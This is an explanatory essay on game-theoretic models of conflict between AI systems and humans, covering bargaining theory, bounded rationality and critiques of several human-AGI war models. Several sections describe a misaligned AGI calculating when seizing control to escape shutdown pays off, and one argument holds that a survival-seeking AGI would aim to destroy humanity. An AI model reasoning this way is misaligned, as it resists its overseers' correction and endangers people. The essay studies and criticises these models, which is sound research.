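# Bounded rationality and flawed agents in game-theoretic models of AI conflict

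## Why rational agents fight, and the ways an agent can fall short of rational

Game-theoretic models of AI conflict describe mathematically how advanced AI systems might come to fight each other, or humans, over something both sides want. These models use older tools. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that game theory could treat conflicts as bargaining problems, in which the parties share an interest in avoiding a fight but disagree about who gets what (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024, *Causes of War*). Political scientists later built formal theories of war on that idea.

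Most game-theoretic models of AI conflict assume perfect play, in which each player knows the game, holds correct beliefs about the others' strategies, and always picks its best action. People, governments, and machines all fall short of this, often in ways we can describe exactly. Bounded rationality is decision-making under such limits, and a flawed agent is a player with at least one of them. To see what a flaw changes, we first need to know why players without flaws would fight.

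### A small game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, all things considered. Suppose two sides, A and B, want the same resource, worth 100. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to press for most of it or to yield. If both press, they fight, and the fight destroys so much that each gets 10.

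| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 80 |
| A presses | A 80, B 20 | A 10, B 10 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. A's best action depends on what B does, which A cannot see, so A has to work with probabilities. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If A thinks B is 40% likely to yield, pressing is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 and yielding is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32, so A presses. Pressing has the higher expected utility whenever A thinks B is more than 25% likely to yield.

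In the literature on war, a "rational" agent is usually one that chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. This rule has some basis in a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. The result shows that an agent chooses this way if its preferences over gambles meet three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings don't go in circles. Second, it never values one gamble infinitely more than another. Third, its preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

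An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. "A presses, B yields" is an equilibrium because B would drop from 20 to 10 by pressing, and A would drop from 80 to 50 by yielding. "A yields, B presses" is another, for the same reason. "Both yield" is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain 30 by pressing. In a third equilibrium, each side presses at random 75% of the time, so they fight about 56% of the time.

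When both press, each gets 10, though both would have preferred the even split. In the theory of war, a conflict is an outcome like this, which every party likes less than some other available outcome. It can arise only in general-sum games, where both sides can gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no outcome is worse for both.

### The puzzle of war

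Both sides know before a war that fighting is costly. They could in principle agree at the start to whatever settlement the war would end in, and keep what the war would consume. Yet wars recur. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any explanation must show what stops the two sides from finding a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The common explanation that each side expected to gain more than the war would cost doesn't show this, because a bargain could give each side as much without the cost.

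Fearon's model treats war as a lottery in which both sides lose something by taking part. Suppose A and B can divide a prize worth 100 in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, B wins all of it with probability 0.4, and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, so A accepts any peaceful share of 50 or more. It is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B accepts any split that gives A 70 or less. The splits that give A between 50 and 70 form the bargaining range, where both sides prefer peace to fighting, except that one side is indifferent at each end point.

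In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 20, regardless of relative strength. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move to 70–90 and stay just as wide. An imbalance of power therefore explains who gets more but does not by itself explain a war. Because the costs are relative to the stakes, a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage.

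The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks especially strong. First, both sides know that there is one true probability of A winning, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake; a leader who did would sooner or later lose the state. Third, the prize is divisible.

### Why rational sides may still fight

One reason is private information, together with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A knows that war would cost B 10, it demands 70 (or slightly less) and B gives in without a war. But suppose A can't tell whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B would concede up to 90 if its costs were 30. Demanding 70 is still safe, while demanding 90 gets A 90 if B's costs are high and a war worth 50 if they are low. If the chance of high costs is 60%, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50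 = 74 on average. That is more than 70, so a perfectly rational A demands 90 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

Which disputes then end in war is partly luck, since one B will accept a demand that another will fight over. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, emphasizes this point. It argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads.

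A learns nothing if B simply says its costs are low, because a B with high costs would say the same to get the gentler demand. Fearon proves that in his model costless talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, so long as A does not choose its demand at random. His example is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written three days earlier that some bluster from St Petersburg was certain. A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more believable because a side that did not mean to fight would hesitate to send it, but sending it carries its own risk of war.

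Strength can be as hard to reveal as resolve. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own reformed army. If it had told the Russians how it meant to win, it might well have spoiled the plan.

Rational sides can also fight when neither has private information, because they cannot commit to a bargain. Suppose striking first is worth 15 percentage points, so A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to keep the peace, and B will concede no more than 55. Both sides still prefer some splits to war, but at least one side always does better by breaking them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, but he thinks smaller ones still matter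 because they narrow the range of stable bargains and make other causes of war more dangerous. An advantage of 5 points, for example, shrinks the range from 50–70 to 55–65.

The other commitment problem is a shift in power. Suppose the prize yields 100 in each of ten periods, war costs each side 10 once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now and will be 0.9 from the second period. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 to B. If B waits, A can hand over the whole first period's 100, but afterwards A will leave B only as much as a war would then give it, which is 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80. Waiting is therefore worth at most 180 to B, so B attacks. Both sides would be better off with a permanent 60–40 split, worth 600 to A and 400 to B, but A cannot commit to keeping it once A is stronger. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later,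 even if it does not fear an attack by A.

Indivisible stakes are the last of Fearon's causes and the one he finds least convincing. If the prize can only go whole to one side, A gets 100 or 0, and neither lies between 50 and 70. Side payments or a lottery can usually solve this. A draw that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 has the same odds as the war and saves each side 10. But whoever loses the draw may decide to fight anyway, so an indivisibility problem often becomes a commitment problem.

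### A longer list for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, might get past Fearon's obstacles. Such systems could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, which would make it hard to bluff, or jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni take this possibility seriously in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), but give three reasons for doubt. Early systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can prove anything about themselves. Building a more transparent successor takes time that a rival could exploit. The facts that determine how willing a very complex agent is to fight may also be too complicated to disclose or check.

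The same work sorts the causes of conflict between rational agents by whether the conflict could happen in equilibrium, where each agent knows the others' strategies (private information aside) and responds to them as well as it can. "Rational" here means only that an agent maximises expected utility.

Four causes of conflict are compatible with equilibrium. Three are close to Fearon's: private information that agents cannot or will not disclose, inability to commit to a cooperative outcome, and an indivisible prize that agents have no way to award by lot. The fourth is settling on a bad equilibrium when a good one is available. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, both do, and neither gains by switching alone.

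The argument that this list is complete works by elimination. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that agents who can make conditional commitments and randomise together can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium of a game is inefficient, one of those abilities must be missing or some agent must hold private information. If an efficient equilibrium exists, the agents may still be in an inefficient one. Clifton calls the argument informal and allows for a few implausible edge cases.

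Two further causes of conflict can occur only when agents are not in equilibrium. The main one is miscoordination, in which each agent aims for some peaceful outcome but their choices are incompatible. The other is fear of being punished for cooperating. For example, if agents act through programs that can read each other's code, an agent might submit a program that always defects, instead of one that cooperates with cooperators, because it suspects that its rival would punish the cooperative program. Clifton thinks this is unlikely, but the definition of rationality does not rule it out.

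The taxonomy does not cover outright spite. If one side prefers fighting to every settlement, no available outcome is better for both, so the fight is not conflict in the sense above. Milder spite still matters because it makes war less unattractive to the spiteful side. This narrows the bargaining range, which makes it easier for the other causes to prevent a settlement.

### Rational, and still out of equilibrium

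Miscoordination matters most for what follows because it shows how little rationality guarantees. In the small game described earlier, if each side believes the other is 40% likely to yield, each calculates an expected payoff of 38 from pressing and 32 from yielding. Both therefore press and get 10, the worst outcome for each, even though neither made a mistake in its reasoning and both beliefs may have been reasonable given the evidence.

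In an equilibrium, knowledge about the other side's beliefs rules this out. Textbook treatments often assume more. *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements* (1993) describes the usual assumption as common knowledge of strategies, payoffs and rationality, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, found that two players need less than this, though what they need is still hard to obtain. If each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture (the probabilities the other assigns to that player's actions), then the conjectures form an equilibrium.

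The example shows why the last condition, that each side knows the other's beliefs, is needed. If B knew that A was rational and that A put the chance of B's yielding at 40%, B could work out that A was going to press. B could then no longer believe that A was 40% likely to yield, so B would yield and there would be no fight. But it is not obvious how a side would come to know its rival's beliefs in a first encounter or an unprecedented crisis. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of results of this type, concludes that they are not a satisfactory justification for equilibrium.

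Miscoordination can also cause war in bargaining. With A's chance of winning back at 0.6, suppose that A commits to accepting no less than 65 and B commits to accepting no less than 45. Each demand is within the bargaining range, but together they total 110, so the two sides fight, with expected payoffs of 50 for A and 30 for B. Making commitments more credible would not help, because the two sides fight when both demands are credible. If committing first is an advantage, they may also enter a commitment race. Clifton notes that Fearon's list omits miscoordination because Fearon assumes that agents find an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists.

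The two groups of causes are harder to separate than the taxonomy suggests. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which attempts to commit to a demand succeed only some of the time and require little sacrifice. In equilibrium, both sides try to commit. War follows whenever both succeed, which happens one time in four if each attempt succeeds half the time. Each side has predicted the other's strategy correctly and taken a calculated risk, but an observer who saw only the two clashing demands could hardly tell this from miscoordination.

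### Bounded rationality

Everything so far concerns agents that reason without error. Baliga and Sjöström state that their survey assumes "no misperceptions or bounded rationality", though they add that other work has relaxed this. Fearon also excluded bounded rationality from his theory, for clarity, but acknowledged that this leaves out some disagreements. Two military staffs with identical information may forecast a war differently because the problem is too complex for them. He suspected that bounded rationality of this kind accounts for more disagreements about relative strength than private information does. A rational leader who met a surprisingly stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader had reasoned this way during a crisis.

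The term "bounded rationality" comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations actually make decisions. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines it as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limited knowledge and computational capacity. In chess, one of Simon's examples, a player has all the relevant information on the board, but working out perfect play by checking every line would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related problem with expected utility theory. The theory implies that someone betting on a distant digit of π should calculate the digit first, even when the calculation costs more than the prize. It treats an agent as already knowing everything that follows from what it knows.

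Simon's best-known alternative is satisficing, in which an agent decides what would be good enough, looks through the options in turn, and stops at the first that reaches that level. In Fearon's model, an A that aims for 55 would take an offer of 55 without working out that B might concede 70. If B is content with 40, they settle at once, and A has skipped the calculation that led it to risk war in the example with unknown costs. If instead A aims for 65 and B for 45, they are stuck until one of them lowers its aim, even though there is a range of bargains that both would prefer to war. Satisficing can therefore help or hinder a settlement, depending on how high the agents aim.

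The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-running disagreement over what models of bounded rationality are for. Many economists treat a bounded agent as one that still maximises, once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Simon wanted to model the procedure an agent follows, including how it searches and when it stops. The procedure matters in models of war because two agents with the same amount of time to think can fail in quite different ways. Their flaws fall roughly into four kinds, each of which violates a different assumption of the standard model.

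| Kind of flaw | Assumption it drops | In the small game |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Beliefs about the game and the other players are correct | A thinks B is 40% likely to yield, when B is certain to press |
| Noisy choice | A player always takes the action it values most | A sees that yielding is better, and one time in ten presses anyway |
| Shallow reasoning | A player thinks through what the others think about it, to the end | A treats B's choice as a coin toss and presses, without asking how B reasons |
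| Limited computation or time | Finding the best action costs nothing and takes no time | A has to act before it has compared its options |

These kinds of failure overlap. Mutual optimism, in which both sides overrate their chances in a war, involves false beliefs, but those beliefs may be false because the forecast was too hard to compute. Shallow reasoning also produces false beliefs about what the other side will do. The distinctions still matter because the failures call for different remedies. Better information corrects a false belief, but it doesn't help an agent that knows the right action and fails to take it.

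A flaw can make war either more or less likely. If A presses and B mistakenly does the opposite of what it intended, the mistake starts a fight when B meant to yield and prevents one when B meant to press.

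## Models of AI conflict that assume perfect play

Most formal models of AI conflict leave out such mistakes. Some would reach much the same result if players made them, while others depend on error-free play at one particular step.

### Attack or ignore

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, presents one of the first formal models of war between humans and AGI. The players are humanity, treated as a single actor, and a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what humans want. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting down or retraining the AGI. For the AGI, it means taking away humans' ability to interfere, perhaps by using cyberattacks or bioweapons. The AGI is strong enough to threaten humanity, but humans have some chance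 against it, and whoever attacks a passive opponent wins permanently.

In this illustrative game, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and war 1,000, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets 0. Attacking therefore gains a side 2,000 if the other does not attack and 1,000 if it does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has one action that is best whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had taken it.

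Neither side has to predict the other's choice to reach this result. Even if humans knew that the AGI chose by tossing a coin, they would do better to attack. But each side does have to be right about its own payoffs, a problem Goldstein discusses in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose that a surprise attack works only 40% of the time and otherwise leads to open war. Attacking a peaceful opponent is then worth 0.4 × 5,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 2,600, which is less than the 3,000 from leaving it alone. Peace would be an equilibrium, but a side that still expected 5,000 from attacking would start a war it should have avoided.

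Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by law. If AGIs could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, humans and AGIs could make many small trades, and over time the gains would exceed what either could win in a war. This approach requires more foresight than the original game did, because a side will give up an attack today for future trade only if it predicts that the other will keep trading.

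A later extension of the game models the case where humans and the AGI already depend on each other economically. With moderate ties, the AGI runs supply chains and balances the power grid, but humans control the power plants and data centres. With deep ties, the AGI also relies on human labour to maintain and expand its hardware, and humans have grown much richer from its work. The table lists the humans' payoff first. The last two rows follow from the payoffs and give the belief at which attacking becomes the better choice.

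| | No ties | Moderate ties | Deep ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,500 / 3,500 | 4,000 / 4,000 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 / 0 | 3,000 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 |
| Only the AGI attacks | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 4,000 | 0 / 3,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Humans do better to attack if they think the AGI will attack with probability | any | above 50% | above 80% |
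| The AGI does better to attack if it thinks humans will attack with probability | any | any | above 67% |

With moderate ties, humans would rather leave a peaceful AGI running than lose its work. They attack only because they infer that attacking is the AGI's best action whatever humans do. This step assumes error-free play, since humans have to trust the AGI to see its best action and take it. A few errors would not change their decision, because they should attack unless they think the AGI is at least 50% likely to miss its best action. An error rate that high is possible, because the AGI loses only 500 out of 4,000 by leaving peaceful humans alone and might easily overlook the gain from attacking.

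Deep ties turn the game into a Stag Hunt. War is still an equilibrium, but so is peace, and perfect play does not determine which one the players reach. That depends on what each expects of the other, and a player would have to be very suspicious of the other before attacking became worthwhile.

### Trust or preempt

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with the AGI's decision alone. The AGI earns a reward r in every period that it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p in each period. It can also seize control, which costs it C once, uses up the current period, and removes the risk of shutdown for ever. A discount factor γ measures its patience. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward next period is worth 99% of the same reward now. Saklakov defines the AGI's incentive to confront humans, Δ, as the value of seizing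 control at once minus the value of never doing so:

Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown, p, is 1%. Cooperating is worth about 50 to the AGI and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AGI gains from a takeover if C is less than about 49. For a less patient AGI, with γ at 0.9 and p at 10%, C would have to be less than about 3.7. Saklakov models an aligned AGI, one whose goals rule out harming humans, by making C so large that the AGI never confronts anyone.

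Saklakov then lets humans respond by either trusting the AGI or preempting it by trying to shut it down, while the AGI either cooperates or fights. He assumes that both sides maximise expected utility and that their incentives are common knowledge. His theorem is that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if Δ is zero or more, and that one can exist if Δ is negative.

Most of the payoffs in this game are only "high", "moderate" or "low", so the proof is easier to check with numbers that fit the ranking. If C is 10, a successful takeover is worth 89 to the AGI.

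| | AGI cooperates | AGI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Humans 10, AGI 50 | Humans 0, AGI 89 |
| Humans preempt | Humans 5, AGI 0 | Humans 2, AGI *x* |

Saklakov's theorem is right that peace is not an equilibrium, because an AGI that humans trust gets 89 by fighting and 50 by cooperating. Saklakov also claims that the only equilibrium is for humans to preempt and the AGI to fight. But the theorem is wrong that preempting is a dominant strategy for humans, meaning that it is best whatever the AGI does, because humans get 10 by trusting a cooperative AGI and only 5 by preempting it.

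Whether the rest of the claim holds depends on *x*, the AGI's payoff when both sides attack. If *x* is 5, the AGI does better to fight whether or not humans preempt, so humans preempt, and Saklakov is right. If *x* is −10, because the AGI uses up resources on a takeover attempt and still loses, the AGI would rather submit if humans preempt, humans would rather trust the AGI if it submits, and the AGI would rather fight if humans trust it. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Humans preempt about 80% of the time and the AGI fights about 71% of the time. They are at peace about 6% of the time, whereas the theorem predicts certain war.

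The theorem also fails when Δ is zero. A trusted AGI then gets the same from fighting as from cooperating. If it cooperates, humans do best to trust it, so neither side gains by switching and peace is an equilibrium. A slight change in the payoffs could destroy this equilibrium. Saklakov argues that humans would strike anyway for fear of betrayal, but equilibrium analysis already assumes that each side knows the other's strategy.

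A more serious problem is what trusting the AGI means in the model. Saklakov computes Δ with some risk of shutdown in every period, even when humans choose to trust. If trusting meant never shutting the AGI down, p would be zero and Δ would be −(C + r), or −11 in this example. The AGI would then lose by fighting however patient it was, and peace would always be an equilibrium. So the theorem requires that humans who leave the AGI running in one period may still shut it down later. That is quite plausible, but it makes the conflict one of Fearon's commitment problems, in which humans cannot credibly promise to leave the AGI alone. Making that promise credible would therefore prevent war just as changing the AGI's goals would.

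This model assumes perfect play in two ways. First, in the basic model, the AGI succeeds at any takeover it attempts. If it succeeded only 60% of the time and got nothing after a failure, attempting a takeover would be worth 0.6 × 99 − 10 = 49.4, slightly less than cooperating. Second, the model assumes that both sides know Δ. Saklakov argues that computing Δ for a complex AGI may be intractable, and suggests treating an incentive of less than 5% as effectively neutral to allow for measurement error. But his theorem depends on whether Δ is above or below zero, however slightly. Humans facing a real AGI would have to rely on an estimate of Δ, and could attack an AGI that had no reason to fight them.

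### Sabotage between states

Research on competition between states to build AGI uses the same kind of reasoning. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, a single-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, then repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

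In the standard theory, repeated dealings make cooperation easier because a country that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. But the victim can retaliate only if it survives with its power intact, and a sufficiently decisive weapon would prevent that.

As in Salib and Goldstein's game, the first result doesn't depend on predictions, because sabotage is the better policy whatever the rival does. Preemption, however, requires a government to judge how close its rival is to a breakthrough, whether the breakthrough would yield a decisive weapon, and whether a strike would stop it. A perfect player may be uncertain about all this, but it weighs the evidence correctly and acts at the right moment. Real governments would have to rely on intelligence about secret software projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for another RAND project, proposes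 mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Root's last extension adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. The countries are as rational as before, but these risks make racing worse for both and could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. These assumptions might motivate the United States to race, but the paper argues that they also imply a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the undermining of liberal democracy. It concludes that states face a trust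 dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each would do better to cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same.

Whether a conflict is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on the payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, presents the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt side by side. All three have two players with two actions each, and they differ only in how each player ranks the four outcomes. A modeller who ranks two outcomes in the wrong order can turn a game with a peaceful equilibrium into one without, and perfect reasoning by the players will not correct the error.

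### Is the grim equilibrium forced?

In an online exchange about his post *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War*, Seth Ahrenbach defended a model in which an AGI has a safety filter that blocks harmful actions with high probability but not with certainty. Humans therefore cannot rule out that the AGI will destroy them, and the AGI knows that they may destroy it first. Each side can wait or destroy the other. Ahrenbach finds an equilibrium in which whoever moves first destroys the other, and infers that an AGI that wants to survive will have destroying humanity as a subgoal.

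A critic in the exchange replied that, with the Soviet Union in place of the AGI, this was John von Neumann's argument for a nuclear first strike. Von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, expected the Soviet Union to build a nuclear arsenal and thought war would then be inevitable, so he wanted the United States to attack before the Soviets had one. The United States never attacked, and there was no nuclear war. Ahrenbach answered that von Neumann's model lacked mutually assured destruction. The critic agreed, and explained that both sides had acquired weapons that could survive a first strike and had committed to using them, so striking first no longer gave either an advantage.

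The critic's broader complaint was that clever people use game theory to turn a real situation into a game, find a horrifying equilibrium, and accept it as inevitable because they cannot fault the mathematics. But a game can have several equilibria, and sometimes the players can be persuaded to play a different game. The critic suggested two less deadly possibilities for AGI: a world in which no single system can gain a decisive advantage, and one in which any attacker ends up worse off than if it had kept the peace.

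Ahrenbach accepted the diagnosis and conceded that his argument would be stronger if he could prove that his equilibrium was the only one. He still thought that an AGI would gain a decisive advantage if it sought one, unless humans had already built in something like mutually assured destruction. Provable alignment would also remove the problem, but he thought each of these proposals changes the game. He agreed that people should try to change it, but argued that the game remains as he described it until someone does. He concluded that the best move for now is not to build AGI.

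Ahrenbach is right that a safeguard nobody has built should not count as part of the present game, but that does not settle how many equilibria the present game has. Suppose each side cares only about surviving. A side that strikes while its opponent waits is certain to survive, but if both wait, there is a 1% risk of accidental destruction. Against an opponent that waits, striking gives a payoff of 1 and waiting gives 0.99, so peace is not an equilibrium. Now suppose the accident risk is the same, but coexistence also brings some benefit, such as trade, which makes surviving in peace worth 1.05. Waiting together is then worth 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and neither side gains by striking first. Ahrenbach's conclusion needs the further claim that peace offers an AGI almost nothing beyond survival, or at least too little to offset the accident risk.

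The two halves of the critic's objection apply to different models. Salib and Goldstein's basic game has only one equilibrium, so they cannot have picked the wrong one, though they agree that the game can change and propose a way to change it. If the same two players have deep economic ties, they have a peaceful equilibrium without any new law. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. It treats building them as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which a weapon lowers its owner's payoff by 1 but lets the owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. Using the weapons once both sides have them is closer to a Stag Hunt, so an argument that the sides must arm does not show that they must then fight.

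### Errors that nobody can predict

The best defence of assuming perfect play, at least for a very capable AI, is that we could not predict the AI's errors, even if it made some. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you within some domain if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

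Efficiency has an epistemic part and an instrumental part. An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning you did to correct its guess. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. If you argue that an AI will attack at noon when midnight would clearly suit it better, the mistake is more likely to be in your argument than in the AI's strategy.

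A chess program can play imperfectly and still be efficient relative to an amateur, in the sense that the amateur can't find flaws in its play to exploit. A program from 1985 might move its queen too often, and a decent amateur could notice and exploit the habit. An ordinary player can find no such habit in a 2015 program, and should conclude that any strange move it makes is better than it looks. The 2015 program is still imperfect, because a stronger program could beat it.

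Efficiency also requires much less than omniscience. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes a machine that looks into the future after each possible output and always picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. This machine could immediately produce the key to a strong code, because it would see which key worked. A real superintelligence could not, and the metaphor is only meant to stop people from imagining that they could talk a superintelligence out of its best plan. Perfect play requires more than efficiency but less than omniscience. A perfect player always finds its best action, however hard the calculation, but it need not know hidden facts, such as its rival's costs of war.

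The defence does not cover every player in these models. Salib and Goldstein's AGI is only moderately powerful, so humans might well predict some of its mistakes. The human side of each game also plays perfectly, though nobody thinks humans are efficient. Arbital explicitly denies that corporations are efficient, as their share prices often jump when they drop a policy that investors had known for years to be a mistake. Governments seem unlikely to do better. Even if two AI systems at war are both efficient relative to humans, one may be able to predict errors in the other that no human could see. In the discussion under Arbital's entry, even a defender of the concept grants that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered."

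Even if an AI is efficient relative to everyone who might model it, that doesn't justify modeling it as making no errors. Errors that nobody can predict individually still occur at some rate and cause some loss. Similarly, an investor who cannot tell whether a share will rise or fall can measure how much it usually moves and buy insurance against a crash.

A bargaining example shows how much this can matter. Let A be an AI for which war is worth 50, as in the earlier example. A forecasts that the largest share B would concede to avoid war is 70. Such forecasts are exactly right 80% of the time, 10 too high 10% of the time and 10 too low 10% of the time. They are unbiased, so A can't know which way to correct them. If A demands 70, B concedes 90% of the time and fights otherwise, which gives A 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68 on average. If A demands 60, it always gets 60, and if it demands 80, it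 gets 53 on average. A therefore demands 70, which is the best anyone could do with the same information.

A is efficient here, and one in ten of its disputes ends in war. Over ten such disputes, the chance of at least one war is about 65%. Anyone who knew A's record could calculate this without being able to predict any of its mistakes. If A's forecasts contained no errors, it would demand exactly what B was willing to concede, and they would never fight.

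An AI's efficiency is a good reason not to rely on it making a particular blunder, and in zero-sum games the minimax theorem gives a separate reason to plan against a perfect opponent. Neither justifies ignoring the AI's errors when estimating the likelihood of war.

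## When a perfect opponent is the worst case, and when it is not

The advice to plan against a perfect opponent usually rests on a short argument:

1. We don't know what mistakes an opponent will make, so we want a plan that holds up against any opponent.
2. An opponent that makes no mistakes will do us the most harm.
3. Therefore, a plan that holds up against a perfect opponent will do at least as well against a weaker one.

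The second step is the weak one, because a perfect opponent does what is best for itself, and that is certain to be worst for us only if our interests are exactly opposed.

### Why the argument works in zero-sum games

Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites, a harbour and a depot. An attacker attacks one site. If the guard is there, the attack fails. Otherwise the defender loses 60 at the harbour or 30 at the depot, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The table shows the defender's loss.

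| | Attack on harbour | Attack on depot |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at harbour | 0 | 30 |
| Guard at depot | 60 | 0 |

If the guard always stands at the harbour, an attacker who knows this takes the depot, and the defender loses 30. The defender does better by choosing at random, with the guard at the harbour two-thirds of the time. The defender then loses 1/3 × 60 = 20 on average if the attacker chooses the harbour, and 2/3 × 30 = 20 if the attacker chooses the depot. Any other mix would raise the average loss at one site above 20. The two-thirds mix is therefore the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case average loss.

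The attacker also has a guarantee. If it attacks the harbour one-third of the time, it gains 20 on average wherever the guard stands. The two guarantees match because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other side can hold it. If x and y are the two sides' strategies, including random ones, and A(x, y) is the first side's expected payoff, then

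max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> A(x, y) = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> A(x, y) = v

The value of the game, v, is −20 for the defender here. The theorem depends on random strategies. Without them, the defender could only be sure of losing no more than 30, and the attacker could not be sure of gaining anything.

In this game, an attacker's mistakes cannot leave the defender worse off than perfect play would, because the attacker's best action against any given plan is the one that takes the most from the defender. Suppose there is also a shed worth 10 that the defender never guards. A perfect attacker ignores it, because either of the other sites yields 20. An attacker that goes to the shed by mistake a quarter of the time takes only 17.5 on average.

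### Why it fails for war

War is a general-sum game, since both sides can lose. Suppose a challenger can attack or hold back, and a defender will retaliate against any attack. Each side's payoff is −100 if there is a war and 0 if there is peace. A perfect challenger never attacks, so both sides get 0. Suppose instead that the challenger understands the payoffs but still attacks by mistake 5% of the time, perhaps because of a faulty order. Each side then loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average. The defender does worse against this challenger than against a perfect one, because deterrence works only if the challenger sees that attacking is a bad idea and acts accordingly.

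The worst case for the defender is a challenger that always attacks, in which case the defender loses 100. Suppose the defender could buy a barrier that made attack impossible. It would pay nothing if it assumed a perfect challenger, up to 100 if it assumed the worst case, and up to 5 if it knew the real error rate.

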